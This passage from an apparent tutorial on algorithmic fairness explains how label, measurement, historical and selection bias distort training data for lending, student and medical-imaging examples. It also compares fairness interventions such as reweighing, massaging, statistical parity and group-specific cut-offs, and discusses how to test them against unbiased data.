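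Statistical parity was the most robust metric across 14 benchmark datasets, as one would expect of a metric that does not use labels. Fawkes and colleagues judged that 69% of the datasets used a proxy label, 85% had selection bias, and all had at least one of the three biases they looked for.

Assumptions can narrow the range considerably. Suppose that everyone in the COMPAS data with a recorded new offence really reoffended, and that the police miss reoffenders at random within each group. The recorded reoffenders in each group are then a random sample of all reoffenders in that group, so the model's false negative rate among them is correct. If the police miss some kinds of people more often, the rate may be wrong. Fawkes and colleagues advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others one by one to see which one produces the result.

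### Evidence from outside the file

The lender can learn more from a few well-chosen checks than from further analysis of the same records. This table shows what each check would find among 100 people in group A=1 if only one explanation were true and the check itself made no errors:

| Check | Label bias | Measurement bias | Historical bias | Selection bias | Preference for casual jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
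| Verify the work of everyone listed as lacking steady work | 0 of 40 wrong | 20 of 60 wrong | 0 of 60 wrong | 0 of 34 wrong | 0 of 60 wrong |
| Re-examine all bad labels | 24 of 64 wrong | 0 of 40 wrong | 0 of 50 wrong | 0 of 40 wrong | 0 of 50 wrong |
| Compare the file with a full list of past borrowers | None missing | None missing | None missing | 30 missing | None missing |
| Send employers identical CVs under different names | Equal responses | Equal responses | Unequal responses | Equal responses | Equal responses |

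Only the last check separates historical bias from a harmless preference, and it is the hardest to interpret. It tests today's employers, while the applicants' careers may depend on decisions employers made ten years ago. It can show that employers discriminate, but not how many of the 60 people would have had steady work without discrimination.

Re-examining labels has a different weakness, because new judges may share the prejudices of the old ones. The lender can hide names and other signs of group membership from them, but an outcome that does not depend on anyone's judgement is better. In the American health cost case, researchers also had records of patients' illnesses, so they could show that the label was biased.

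Records of how data were collected can reveal selection bias when the data alone cannot. The Dutch tax administration used a model to choose which recipients of childcare benefits to investigate for fraud, and it falsely accused thousands of parents. The model rated people without Dutch nationality as a higher risk. *How to be fair?* cites an analysis which found that the training data relied heavily on tips from the public. If people were quicker to report foreigners than Dutch citizens for the same offence, foreigners who committed fraud would be overrepresented in the training data. The reliance on tips makes this plausible, but it does not show how large the effect was.

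Experts and the people affected may know about practices that left no trace in the data, such as a branch manager discouraging some customers from applying. Language models may also provide background knowledge. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) describes using them to suggest, from variable names, which way the arrows in a causal graph should point. This may help with obvious cases, but a language model given only the column names has no information about how a particular lender's officers behaved.

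### How strongly to state a claim

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ask how much confidence an auditor should express when the graph is uncertain. They applied three discovery algorithms to the Adult data and looked for paths to income:

| Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| PC | A direct arrow from sex to income, and several indirect paths |
| GES (searches for the graph with the best score) | A direct path from sex, and no path from race |
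| FCI (allows for unobserved common causes) | A path from marital status, with the influence of sex, race and age unresolved |

GES found no path from race to income in these data. An auditor who ran only GES might overstate this result and report that race does not affect income. But the data contain no measure of inherited wealth or discrimination by employers, for example, so the algorithm could not have found a path through either.

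Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors grade each claim separately as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, depending on whether it holds under other plausible graphs. Auditors would record the grade on a "Causal Card", along with the assumptions behind the claim, what is missing from the data and what the institution decided to do. The grades have no numerical thresholds, so two auditors could disagree about them, but readers of the card could see why.

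A lender with the historical bias file could grade its claims like this:

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Group A=1 has steady work less often | Stable, once the lender has verified the employment field |
| A third of the group's members without steady work would have it in a fair labour market | Assumption-sensitive, because it depends on the 60% taken from group A=0 |
| Discrimination by employers caused the gap | Unresolved without evidence about employers |

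The lender can act before a claim is resolved. Zanna and colleagues argue that the possibility of serious harm can justify precautions before the evidence is conclusive. If the lender suspects its officers of label bias, for instance, it could have a second officer review their rejections while it investigates. That would be cheap and easy to reverse, whereas changing thousands of labels using a guessed flip rate could introduce a new bias.

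## Choosing an intervention once the mechanism is known

Each common method for making a classifier fairer suits some kinds of bias and fails under others. In the unbiased version of the lending example, a lender with a cut-off of 50% would approve everyone with steady work, who make up 60% of each group. The table shows how close some simple policies come to this. Each cell gives group A=0 first and group A=1 second.

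| | Label bias | Measurement bias | Historical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals, model with A, 50% cut-off | 60%, 0% | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% |
| Approvals, model without A, 50% cut-off | 60%, 60% | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% |
| Approvals, statistical parity at 60% | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% |
| Repayment among those approved under parity | 80%, 80% | 80%, 69% | 80%, 63% |

### Removing the sensitive attribute

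Without A, the steady workers of both groups share one score. Under label bias, that score is 64%, the average of 80% and 48%, so the lender approves them all. But if officers marked down more than three quarters of the good borrowers in group A=1, the shared score would fall below 50% and the lender would reject everyone. Removing A also achieves little if other features act as proxies for it. Kamiran and Calders (2011) call this the redlining effect in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*.

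Under measurement and historical bias, the disadvantage is in the employment column, which the model still uses after A is removed. Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data, where removing A changed nothing when historical bias affected a feature. When measurement bias affected a feature, removing A made the model less accurate and created gaps between the groups on every fairness metric they considered.

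### Requiring equal approval rates

Statistical parity restores the right decisions under label bias because steady workers in group A=1 still rank above the rest of their group, even though the group has too many bad labels.

Under measurement bias, the file lists only 40 of every 100 people in group A=1 as steady workers. To reach 60 approvals, the lender has to pick 20 more from the other 60, who all look alike in the file. On average, fewer than seven of those 20 will be misrecorded steady workers. About 41 of the 60 borrowers (69%) repay. Under historical bias, the extra 20 repay at a rate of 30%, so 38 of the 60 (63%) repay. The extra loans may be justified as redress, but under parity they do not go specifically to the people whom employers turned away.

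*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) notes that enforcing parity when groups have different rates of good outcomes raises the error rate for some people. It adds that lower accuracy need not be a problem if the labels reflect discrimination. Both points hold in the lending example, so the lender has to know what caused the gap.

### Requiring equal approval rates among good borrowers

Equal opportunity, one of the two conditions of equalised odds, requires that people with good outcomes have the same chance of approval in both groups.

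Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that enforcing equal opportunity (equal approval rates among good borrowers in each group) on biased labels can recover the best classifier for the unbiased world. This works in the lending example because the officers removed good labels at random, so the remaining ones are a fair sample. Approving all steady workers means approving 48 of the 60 good borrowers in each group, or 80%. In the biased file, group A=1 has only 36 good labels, but about 29 of them belong to steady workers, which is again 80%.

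Equalised odds also compares approval rates among people with bad labels. The right policy approves 30% of them in group A=0 and 49% in group A=1, where many bad labels are wrong. A lender that enforced equalised odds on this file could not use the right policy.

The proof assumes that the best classifier approves the same share of both groups and has the same error rate in each, with errors occurring at random. The disadvantaged group must also be small enough. If it makes up at most a third of the population and the error rate is below a quarter, the method works for any amount of label bias short of flipping every good label. Under those conditions, a classifier that rejected everyone in the small group would also have to reject everyone in the large group, and would lose too much accuracy.

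Baumann and colleagues got the opposite result. With biased labels, equal opportunity failed and parity worked. The results probably differ because different people lose their good labels. Blum and Stangl remove good labels at random, whereas Baumann and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from a score, so borderline candidates lose their good labels and the strongest candidates keep theirs.

Blum and Stangl also call parity inadequate under label bias, which seems too strong. Wrong labels don't change anyone's features, so a classifier that approves equal shares of both groups still does so on the biased data. For the same model, *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives exact conditions under which parity recovers the best classifier. If label bias is the only source of error, parity recovers it whenever the disadvantaged group is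 a minority.

### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders propose two ways to change the training data instead. The first, reweighing, keeps every label but gives each record a weight that depends on its group and label:

W(a, y) = P(A=a) × P(Y=y) / P(A=a, Y=y),

where all the probabilities come from the data. In their example, employers hired four of five men and two of five women. A hired woman gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5, a rejected woman 0.67, a hired man 0.75 and a rejected man 2. After weighting, 60% of each sex count as hired.

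*How to be fair?* shows that this reverses one form of selection bias, because the weights also multiply a group's odds of a good outcome by a constant. The reversal is exact if selection left the overall share of good outcomes unchanged.

The branch that destroyed half its files on repaid loans does not meet that condition. Reweighing its file together with that of group A=0 gives steady workers in both groups a score of 75% and everyone else 24%. This treats the groups alike, but the scores are below the true rates of 80% and 30% because reweighing keeps the overall share of repaid loans at the file's 53% instead of the true 60%. Blum and Stangl use a variant that changes only the weight of good outcomes in the disadvantaged group. Here it would double that weight and recover the true rates exactly.

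Under label bias, reweighing leads to the right decisions in the lending example but the wrong scores, giving steady workers 71% in group A=0 and 60% in group A=1. Under measurement bias, both groups repay equally often, so every weight is 1 and reweighing has no effect.

Reweighting can fail when two biases occur together. Blum and Stangl describe a case in which a quarter of each group deserves a good label. If the disadvantaged group has 400 people, 100 of them deserve one. If 200 of the other 300 are missing from the data and half of the deserving 100 are mislabelled, the data contains 50 good labels among 200 people. That is still a quarter, so the weights change nothing. But half of the deserving people have bad labels, so the right classifier disagrees with 50 labels in this group, as does one that rejects the whole group, and a learner that minimizes error has no basis for choosing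 between them.

### Changing labels near the boundary

The second method, massaging, swaps labels. A preliminary model ranks everyone. The highest-ranked people with bad labels in the disadvantaged group then get good ones, and equally many of the lowest-ranked people with good labels in the other group get bad ones. The number of swaps is

M = gap × N₁ × N₀ / N,

where N₁ and N₀ are the sizes of the two groups and N is their total. For the ten job applicants, this is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1.

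In the lending file with label bias, the gap is 24 points, so M is 12. The lender relabels 12 steady workers in group A=1 as good, and about seven of them actually are good borrowers. It also relabels as bad 12 people in group A=0 who repaid without steady work and whose original labels were right. In the new data, nobody without steady work in that group is recorded as repaying. The decisions at a 50% cut-off are still correct, but the scores are now wrong in both groups.

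Massaging is therefore best suited to label bias that affects borderline cases and takes favourable labels from one group and gives them to the other. It doesn't mitigate historical bias in the lending example, although the course notes *Pre-processing Algorithms* describe it as an attempt to do so. The 10-point gap there requires five swaps, and the five people promoted in group A=1 are the highest ranked, so they already have steady work. Approvals remain at 60% and 40%.

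### Why parity overshoots after selection bias

*How to be fair?* proves that a model which is right about everyone can still show a gap between groups when someone tests it on selected data. For one group, let q(x) be the share of good outcomes in the file among people with features x, and p(x) the true share. Let δ be the chance that a good outcome stays in the file divided by the chance that a bad one does. Selection multiplies the odds by δ, and solving for the true share gives

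p(x) = q(x) / (δ + (1 − δ) q(x)).

The same formula links the group's overall rate in the file to its true overall rate.

**Theorem 6.4** compares the right model's average prediction, the mean of p(x) over the people in the file, with the group's true rate. If good outcomes are more likely to go missing (δ < 1), the formula describes a curve that bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of such a curve's values is at most its value at the average, so the average prediction is at most the true rate. If bad outcomes are more likely to go missing (δ > 1), the curve bends upwards and the average prediction is at least the true rate. The two are equal only if δ = 1 or the features do not help to predict the outcome.

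Theorem 6.5 applies this to two groups with the same true rate. If one group's good outcomes are more likely to go missing than its bad ones, and the other group has no selection bias or the opposite kind, the right model's average on the file is below the common rate in the first group and at or above it in the second. This gap remains however many records there are.

At the branch with the destroyed files, most of the missing people had steady work, so only 36 of the 70 people left in group A=1 do. The right model gives this group an average score of (36 × 0.8 + 34 × 0.3) / 70 = 56%, compared with 60% for group A=0. To approve 60% of each group in the file, the lender has to approve 42 of the 70, including six people without steady work. Among new applicants, where 60% of each group has steady work, the same policy would approve 67% of group A=1 and 60% of group A=0.

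### Six models under two biases

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, had already observed this in experiments. They simulated data in which the true labels did not depend on group, added bias and trained six models:

- an ordinary model trained on the biased labels
- the same kind of model trained on the unbiased labels, as an ideal
- a random guesser
- a model trained after reweighing
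- a model with a penalty for unequal average predictions, calculated on the training data
- a model with the same penalty, calculated on a large set of people without labels.

Under label bias, the three fairness methods were more accurate than the ordinary model when tested on unbiased labels, and the difference grew as the bias increased. When tested on biased labels, they sometimes looked less accurate. Wick and colleagues also added label bias to the COMPAS data, where the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ. Enforcing parity there reduced accuracy at low levels of label bias and improved it only once the bias was strong.

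The selection-bias experiment made people with good labels in the disadvantaged group increasingly rare in the training data. The ordinary model became unfair to that group, while reweighing and the penalty on the training data overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. All three lost accuracy. The penalty on unlabelled people kept the two groups' approval rates almost equal throughout.

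The theorems explain most of this. Label bias does not change the features, so the right model shows no gap on the biased data, and parity is a sensible target. After selection bias, the right model shows a gap on the training data, and forcing that gap to zero overcorrects. The unlabelled people had not been through the selection, so the gap measured on them was the true one.

A lender could do the same by calculating the gap on all its applicants instead of on past borrowers. This works only if the applicants are not themselves a biased sample. In the published reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (NeurIPS 2019), one reviewer called the assumption that the unlabelled data are fair a critical limitation.

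The reweighing result is harder to explain. *How to be fair?* presents reweighing as a success against selection bias, but Wick and colleagues report that it overcompensated. Their selection-bias experiment also contained 20% label bias, which may be part of the reason.

*How to be fair?* then tests these predictions in simulations. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier so that a second model cannot guess people's group from its predictions, performed best under label bias and struggled under selection bias, as the theory predicts. Reweighing did poorly under label bias, also as predicted, but it did poorly under selection bias too, where the theory favours it. The paper has no firm explanation, but suggests that its classifier, a random forest, may respond less to weights than other models do. A method that suits the mechanism in theory can still fail with a particular classifier.

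### One cut-off for each group

Correcting for label bias is equivalent to using a separate cut-off for each group, and the same is true of selection bias, because neither normally changes the order of scores within a group. Sharma and Deshpande show that a single formula covers both:

recorded score = (P × true score + Q) / (R × true score + S),

with constants that depend on the group and the bias. A 50% cut-off on the true scores then corresponds to a lower one on the recorded scores of group A=1:

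| What happened to group A=1 | Recorded score when the true score is 50% |
|---|---|
| Officers marked down 40% of good borrowers | 30% |
| The branch destroyed half its files on repaid loans | 33% |
| Both | 20% |

Correcting scores group by group therefore does not avoid an objection to separate cut-offs. The corrected scores are more useful than separate cut-offs only if the lender also needs them for something else, such as setting interest rates.

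Separate cut-offs are less useful under measurement bias because a lower cut-off for group A=1 approves either all 60 people the file lists as lacking steady work or none of them.

### Better data or an explicit model

Collecting data helps most when it replaces the faulty part of the dataset. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* found that label bias harmed fairness considerably more than a shortage of records from the disadvantaged group did. A lender with prejudiced officers should therefore re-examine old labels before it gathers new ones from the same officers. Under historical bias, the records are already accurate, and collecting more of them will not show what a fair labour market would have produced.

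An explicit model of the bias, such as the logic programs of Adriaensen and colleagues, can represent several mechanisms at once and leave real differences between groups in place, but the analyst has to supply the flip rates. Each of the fixed methods implicitly relies on an assumption in place of these rates, usually that the groups are equal.

| Intervention | Label bias | Measurement bias | Historical bias | Selection bias |
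|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | Works if other features do not reveal A and the bias is moderate | Harmful: the model cannot tell whose record to doubt | No effect: the disadvantage is in the features | Can give right decisions, but the scores are wrong |
| Statistical parity | Works if the true rates are equal | Equal rates, but cannot find the misrecorded people | Untargeted redress, with more defaults | Overshoots if calculated on the selected data |
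| Equal opportunity | Works if good labels disappear at random | Approves extra people, but cannot find the misrecorded | Ignores people who would have repaid in a fair world | Works if good outcomes disappear at random |
| Reweighing | Often right decisions, but wrong scores | No effect: the outcomes are already equal | Changes the weight of outcomes, not people's work | The case it fits, if the overall rate is right |
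| Massaging | Works best if borderline labels are wrong | No effect: there is no gap in the labels | Replaces true labels and leaves the features alone | Replaces true labels, although people are missing |
| Separate cut-offs | Exact if the flip rates are known | Cannot separate people with the same record | Redress for everyone above the lower cut-off | Exact if the selection rates are known |
| Better data | Re-examine labels | Verify the feature: the only way to find the right people | Needs evidence about discrimination itself | Recover missing records |
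| Explicit model | Recovers true scores if the flip rates are right | Right on average, not for each person | Estimates the fair world, not actual repayment | Corrects the odds if the selection rates are right |

### When the lender may not use A

Separate cut-offs treat two people with identical files differently because of their group, and so does any model that takes A as an input. Anti-discrimination law often restricts this, even if the purpose is to correct a bias. Kamiran and Calders designed their methods to use A in training but not in decisions. They discuss the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which made it unlawful for lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and other characteristics, and a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that, from December 2012, stopped insurers from charging women less, despite evidence that men had more accidents.

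The rules have changed since then. The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows developers of high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. This exception covers developing a system and does not in itself permit separate cut-offs. Under a presidential order of April 2025, US federal agencies are to give low priority to enforcing rules against policies that merely have unequal effects. The order did not lift the ban on treating applicants differently because of their group. A lender needs current advice for its own country, state and sector before it uses A in decisions.

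Such a restriction matters less under label bias, because the lender can use A to correct training and then discard it. The restriction is a serious obstacle under measurement bias, where the same record means different things in different groups. The lender can sometimes replace A with the cause of the error, such as days on maternity leave, although the law may treat that as a stand-in for sex. It could also verify the employment of every applicant with a poor record. For historical bias, the lender could offer smaller loans or easier terms to everyone without steady work, which would reach many others as well as the people whom employers turned away.

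### An order for the decisions

1. **Decide whether to predict reality or the unbiased world.** If the answer is the unbiased world, agree on who pays when real outcomes fall short. Without such an agreement, do not use the corrected scores to make decisions.
2. **Find evidence for the mechanism.** If the evidence is unclear, check a sample of labels, features and missing records first. In the meantime, take only steps that are easy to reverse.
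3. **Repair the data where possible.** Choose a better label, verify the doubtful feature or recover the missing people. This is the best option under measurement bias.
4. **Find out whether the law allows A in training, in decisions or in neither.** This may rule out separate cut-offs before anyone spends time on them.
5. **Choose the simplest intervention that fits the mechanism.** Removing A may be enough for moderate label bias. Several biases at once, or real differences between the groups, usually require an explicit model.
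6. **Repeat the decisions over the plausible range of flip rates.** If many of them change, collect data that would narrow the range.
7. **Do not build the model if the problem remains.** This applies if the labels say almost nothing about the true outcome, if plausible assumptions lead to opposite decisions about many people and no new data can settle the matter, or if mistakes would cause serious harm that nobody could undo.

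## Testing a correction against unbiased data

A lender that has chosen a correction still has to check that it works. The usual test is to hold back some records during training and see how well the model predicts them. But those records contain the same bias as the rest, so models that reproduce it score higher.

In the label bias example, officers marked down 40% of the good borrowers in group A=1. A model that copies the officers, with a 50% cut-off, approves nobody in that group. A corrected model approves the steady workers in both groups. The table shows how often each is right:

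| | Tested on the officers' labels | Tested on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the officers | 70% | 58% |
| Corrected model | 69% | 76% |

The wrong model scores slightly better on the officers' labels, although it is 18 points worse on true outcomes. Fairness metrics that use labels, such as equalised odds, can be misleading in the same way. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that many metrics assume the recorded labels are true, and that papers often mention label bias but rarely measure it.

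### Three better yardsticks

**Synthetic data** come from equations, so the researcher knows every true value. The researcher can use them to test a correction for any mechanism, but only under the conditions assumed in those equations.

**Relabelled samples** are real records that someone has re-examined. A small sample can be enough to choose between two models. Among 100 members of group A=1, the two models above disagree about the 60 steady workers. Re-examination would show that 48 of them are good borrowers, while the officers labelled only 29 as good.

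**Later outcomes** cost nothing extra, but the lender sees them only for people who got a loan. If the officers' labels also decide who gets a loan, everyone approved in both groups repays. Repayment records would then look fair, although the officers refused 40% of the good borrowers in one group. To find those people, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of rejected applicants and accept the defaults.

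Relabelling and later outcomes cannot test a correction for historical bias, because the corrected scores are not meant to match actual repayment. Synthetic data can test whether the correction is calculated properly, but not whether the right unbiased world was chosen.

### Two ways to generate biased data

Bias on Demand, the generator by Baumann and colleagues, builds each person in steps. It draws the group A at random, then resources R, such as salary. A second feature Q, such as the part of a city where someone lives, can depend on both. A hidden score combines them,

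S = α₁R − α₂Q − βA + N,

where α₁ and α₂ set the influence of the features, β is the historical bias on the outcome and N is random variation. The outcome Y is 1 if S exceeds a threshold. For measurement bias, the generator replaces R or S with a proxy. It can also hide R from the model or leave out part of group A=1. Baumann and colleagues offer it as an open-source package.

In the main experiments, they raised the level of one bias at a time from 0 to 9 and trained a random forest on the data. They compared the plain model with one that did not use A, and with versions whose cut-offs were set to enforce statistical parity or equal opportunity.

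With historical bias on R, the gaps between groups grew in proportion to the bias. Enforcing parity equalised approvals, but accuracy fell as the bias increased, and several other gaps widened. Enforcing equal opportunity did not reduce accuracy, but it made the reliability of predictions differ more between groups. With measurement bias on R, the plain model stayed fair and lost only a little accuracy, because it could use A to correct for the bias in the proxy.

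When the label was biased, accuracy on the true outcome fell steadily as the bias grew. Removing A worked as well as enforcing parity here. Equal opportunity failed, but anyone who had only the biased labels could have judged the resulting model both fair and accurate.

Parity succeeds partly because the generator subtracts the same amount from every score in group A=1. Baumann and colleagues warn that parity would work less well if the bias also depended on other variables.

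Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, simulate a population instead. Their loan applicants trade with one another and join networks of people they trust. Members of the privileged group start with 50 to 89 units of wealth, and everyone else starts with 30 to 59. A prejudice setting of up to 0.6 raises one group's loan scores and lowers the other's by that proportion. The researchers combine four levels of prejudice with four group sizes to create 16 scenarios, and they flip 5% of the labels at random.

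When the models trained on all the data at once, a parity constraint gave the fairest results in all 16 scenarios, and an equalised odds constraint matched the simulated approvals most closely in 14. Inácio and colleagues conclude that corrections always reduce predictive performance to some extent. But they measure performance against approvals that include the prejudice, so a perfect correction would score worse than no correction. The test would have been better if the simulator had also recorded what each decision would have been without prejudice.

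### Ten thousand synthetic records

Adriaensen and colleagues tested their logic programs on datasets of 10,000 records. Each record describes a person by group, a main feature such as income and three related features such as education, all binary. A hidden score adds up the favourable features and a large random term, and the true outcome is good if the score passes a threshold.

With the published settings, the random term limits even the best possible model to 71% accuracy. Approving everyone would be correct for 64% of people, so reasonable methods will differ little in accuracy.

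They compared their method with five others:

- a network trained on the biased data, as a lower limit
- a network trained on the unbiased data, as an upper limit
- a network trained on the biased data without A
- massaging
- the first network with its cut-offs adjusted to give statistical parity.

They then raised the probability that a good label or feature in group A=1 turns bad. The experiments on label and measurement bias also included random errors at a rate of 10%. For these two biases, the trained network received true features during testing. For historical bias, it received biased features, which the program then corrected.

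With the correct flip rates, their method came close to the upper limit under all three biases, both in accuracy and in the gap between the groups' average scores. The other three corrections generally closed the gap but were less accurate on the unbiased data.

To test corrections on groups that really differed, Adriaensen and colleagues added one point to every score in group A=0, which gave true rates of about 64% and 47%. After they added label bias, only their correction kept this 17-point gap.

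### What a wrong flip rate does

A lender will rarely know the exact flip rate. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore fixed the true rate at 0.3, again with groups that really differed, and had their program assume other rates. Accuracy was highest and the gap closest to the true one when the assumed rate was right. They report that small errors in the assumed rate made little difference.

The label bias equation suggests that this holds for decisions but not for scores. An assumed rate of 0.2 multiplies every true chance in group A=1 by 0.7/0.8, and an assumed rate of 0.4 multiplies it by 0.7/0.6. With the published settings, a network that fitted the data perfectly would give these scores:

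| Favourable features | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 11% | 23% | 40% | 60% | 77% | 47% |
| Score if the assumed rate is 0.2 | 9% | 20% | 35% | 52% | 68% | 41% |
| Score if the assumed rate is 0.4 | 12% | 26% | 47% | 70% | 90% | 55% |

Nobody crosses the 50% cut-off, so accuracy stays the same, but the gap between the groups' average scores becomes 23 or 9 points instead of 17. A lender that uses scores to set interest rates would need a more precise estimate of the flip rate than one that only approves or rejects applicants.

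### How many clean records a flip rate needs

To estimate the rate at which good labels turn bad, the lender needs people from group A=1 whose true label is good, and counts how many have a bad label in the file. Adriaensen and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a share in a random sample is likely to be from the true share. For an error of at most ε with confidence γ, the sample must satisfy

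n ≥ ln(2 / (1 − γ)) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.10 at 95% confidence, this gives ln(40) / 0.02 = 184.4. The lender needs 185 people, although the paper rounds down to 184.

These 185 must all belong to the group and have a good true label, which the lender learns only by re-examining them. The total sample has to be larger. In the lending example, 60% of group A=1 would repay, and the group makes up half of all applicants:

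| Flip rate in group A=1 | Largest error | People needed with that true label | Sample from group A=1 | Sample from all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good to bad | 10 points | 185 | 309 | 617 |
| Good to bad | 5 points | 738 | 1,230 | 2,460 |
| Bad to good | 10 points | 185 | 463 | 925 |

If the group made up only a tenth of applicants, the lender would need to sample 3,084 applicants instead of 617, so it is better to sample from the group directly. These totals are averages, so a sample of 309 from the group would contain enough good borrowers only about half the time. The lender would need about 335 for a 95% chance.

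Hoeffding's inequality also gives a conservative sample size. The usual normal approximation needs at most 97 people for the same precision, about half as many, so a lender with a small budget could reasonably start there.

### Students with two sets of labels

Few datasets contain both real prejudice and true labels. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes one that does, with exam results and details such as study time and alcohol consumption for 856 school students, half of them girls.

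Participants in an experiment each saw eight student profiles, ranked the students and predicted their grades. Some had first seen material suggesting that boys do worse at school. One version showed two boys with grades of 5 and 10 out of 20 and a girl with 17. Another showed statistics in which more than six absences made boys about 15% more likely to fail, but girls only about 4%.

Lenders then changed the labels of the two lowest-ranked students in each set to "fail" and those of the two highest to "pass". The flip rates follow from the published counts:

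| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 361 of 428 (84%) | 346 of 428 (81%) |
| Have a biased label of "pass" | 324 of 428 (76%) | 248 of 428 (58%) |
| Flip rate, pass to fail | 54 of 361 (15%) | 105 of 346 (30%) |
| Flip rate, fail to pass | 17 of 67 (25%) | 7 of 82 (9%) |

In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, Lenders and Calders (2022) treat the exam results as fair because every student could take the exam. Rejected job applicants, by contrast, never get to show how well they would have done the job.

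The two sets of labels lead to different conclusions about the same methods. When Lenders trained models on the biased labels and tested them on those labels, massaging looked effective. When the models were tested on the exam results, massaging narrowed the gap between boys and girls but lost accuracy, because it did not reliably pass the students who deserved to pass.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared fairness methods on the same students. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the exam results. The methods that balanced fairness and accuracy better on the biased labels did worse on the exam results. This is strong evidence that the reversal also occurs outside simulations, though it comes from one small dataset.

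Adriaensen and colleagues tested their label bias program on these data using the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted passes that were correct with the share of actual passes that were predicted. On the exam results, their method scored higher than the other corrections, but its score was further from the upper limit than on synthetic data. On the biased labels, the other corrections appeared to do better.

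Two simpler programs did better still. The first used the assumption that no failing student was labelled as passing, and the second used the assumption that all the girls' labels were right. The table shows that both assumptions are false, but they remove some badly estimated rates from the program. The fail-to-pass rates were estimated from only 67 girls and 82 boys, so by Hoeffding's inequality they can be off by up to 17 and 15 percentage points, respectively.

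The simpler programs also magnify errors less. The correction divides by 1 minus the sum of the two flip rates, which is 0.60 for the girls in the table, or 0.85 without the fail-to-pass rate. As another possible reason, Adriaensen and colleagues suggest that a classifier may struggle to learn what remains once a detailed program has explained much of the data.

Even the full program leaves out part of the prejudice, because it uses one pair of flip rates for boys and one for girls, while participants also judged students by their habits. The 272 students who studied for less than two hours make up 32% of the data but received 59% of the wrong fails (94 of 159). A program with separate rates for these students might do better, but it would have to estimate each rate from fewer students.

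### Photographs of faces

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. The labels are often inconsistent, and other researchers had published a cleaned version of one label, "mouth slightly open". Adriaensen and colleagues trained one image network on the original labels and another on the cleaned ones. The second network's F1 score was 10.18% higher when both were tested on cleaned labels.

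The correction achieved part of this improvement without training directly on the cleaned labels. Correcting for smiling, blur and high cheekbones together gave a much higher F1 score than correcting for any one of them, and brought the gaps between groups much closer to the true ones. Correcting only for smiling leaves the errors related to blur in place.

Whether someone's mouth is open has little to do with justice, so this mainly tests whether the method works on images. It still suggests that correcting for sex alone may leave much of the bias in place if the errors also depend on age or ethnicity.

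### The advantage of known flip rates

Adriaensen and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the others because it can model the relevant bias. Their method also used information that removing A, massaging and parity did not. Its flip rates came from the equations that generated the data in the synthetic tests, and from the clean labels in the tests on students and photographs.

The comparison therefore shows how much accurate knowledge of the bias helps, but not which method a lender without that knowledge should choose. A more even test would give every method the same clean sample of, say, 300 people. One method could use it to estimate flip rates, another to set cut-offs and a third as extra training data.

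In the synthetic tests, the program also assumed the same bias mechanism that had generated the data. Adriaensen and colleagues varied the flip rate but did not, for example, test the label bias program on data with measurement bias. For a lender that is unsure of the graph, assuming the wrong mechanism would be a more worrying mistake than using the wrong flip rate.

### How a test can mislead

- **"Clean" labels can carry historical bias.** The exam results correctly show who passed, but family support or money for a tutor may have affected who did. Lenders warns that the dataset cannot test whether a method makes up for such inequalities, and Adriaensen and colleagues leave them out of their analysis.
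- **The starting data may already contain bias.** Many tests add errors to an existing dataset and treat the original labels as true. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) does this, but also considers the case where the originals were biased, and warns that nobody can then determine the unbiased labels.
- **The simulation may share the method's assumptions.** Lenders points out that developers tend to simulate the kind of discrimination their method was designed for. Data that flip labels at random within each group suit a program that assumes exactly this.
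- **The metric may suit one method.** On American data about public health insurance, Defrance and colleagues found that adjusting cut-offs left the accuracy of decisions at 78.8%, the same as without a correction. But when they measured how well the output ranked people, the result fell from 81.2% to 69.5%.
- **Methods may approve different numbers of people.** *Reranking individuals* (2024) warns that accuracy is then a poor basis for comparison. A lender with money for 100 loans should compare the best 100 applicants under each method.
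- **The re-examined sample may not be random.** If the lender reviews only the files of people who complained, it will probably overestimate the flip rate.
- **The same clean records may serve twice.** A lender that uses them to set the flip rates and then to test the result will make the correction look better than it is. It should divide the sample first.
- **The test may use better features than the lender will have.** A model that does well with verified employment records may do much worse with the faulty form that new applicants fill in.

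## Working through a case: medical images

A lender can delete the column for group membership, but a hospital can't do the same with an X-ray, because the image itself contains traces of sex, age and ethnicity. A neural network trained only to find disease may use these traces. The hospital therefore has to work out both how group membership influenced its data and how much the images reveal about it.

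### A graph for diagnosis from images

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, use A for the sensitive attribute, Z for the patient's true condition, which nobody observes directly, and Y for the recorded diagnosis. Their Z and Y thus correspond to Y and Ỹ in the lending example. They split the image into features that the disease causes, X_Z, and features that group membership causes, X_A, such as skin colour in a photograph of a mole. The graph without bias is

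A → X_A, Z → X_Z, Z → Y.

Here the outcome causes the features, since disease produces the shadow on the lung, whereas in the lending example steady work leads to repayment. Data are unbiased if X_A does not help to predict the recorded diagnosis once X_Z is known:

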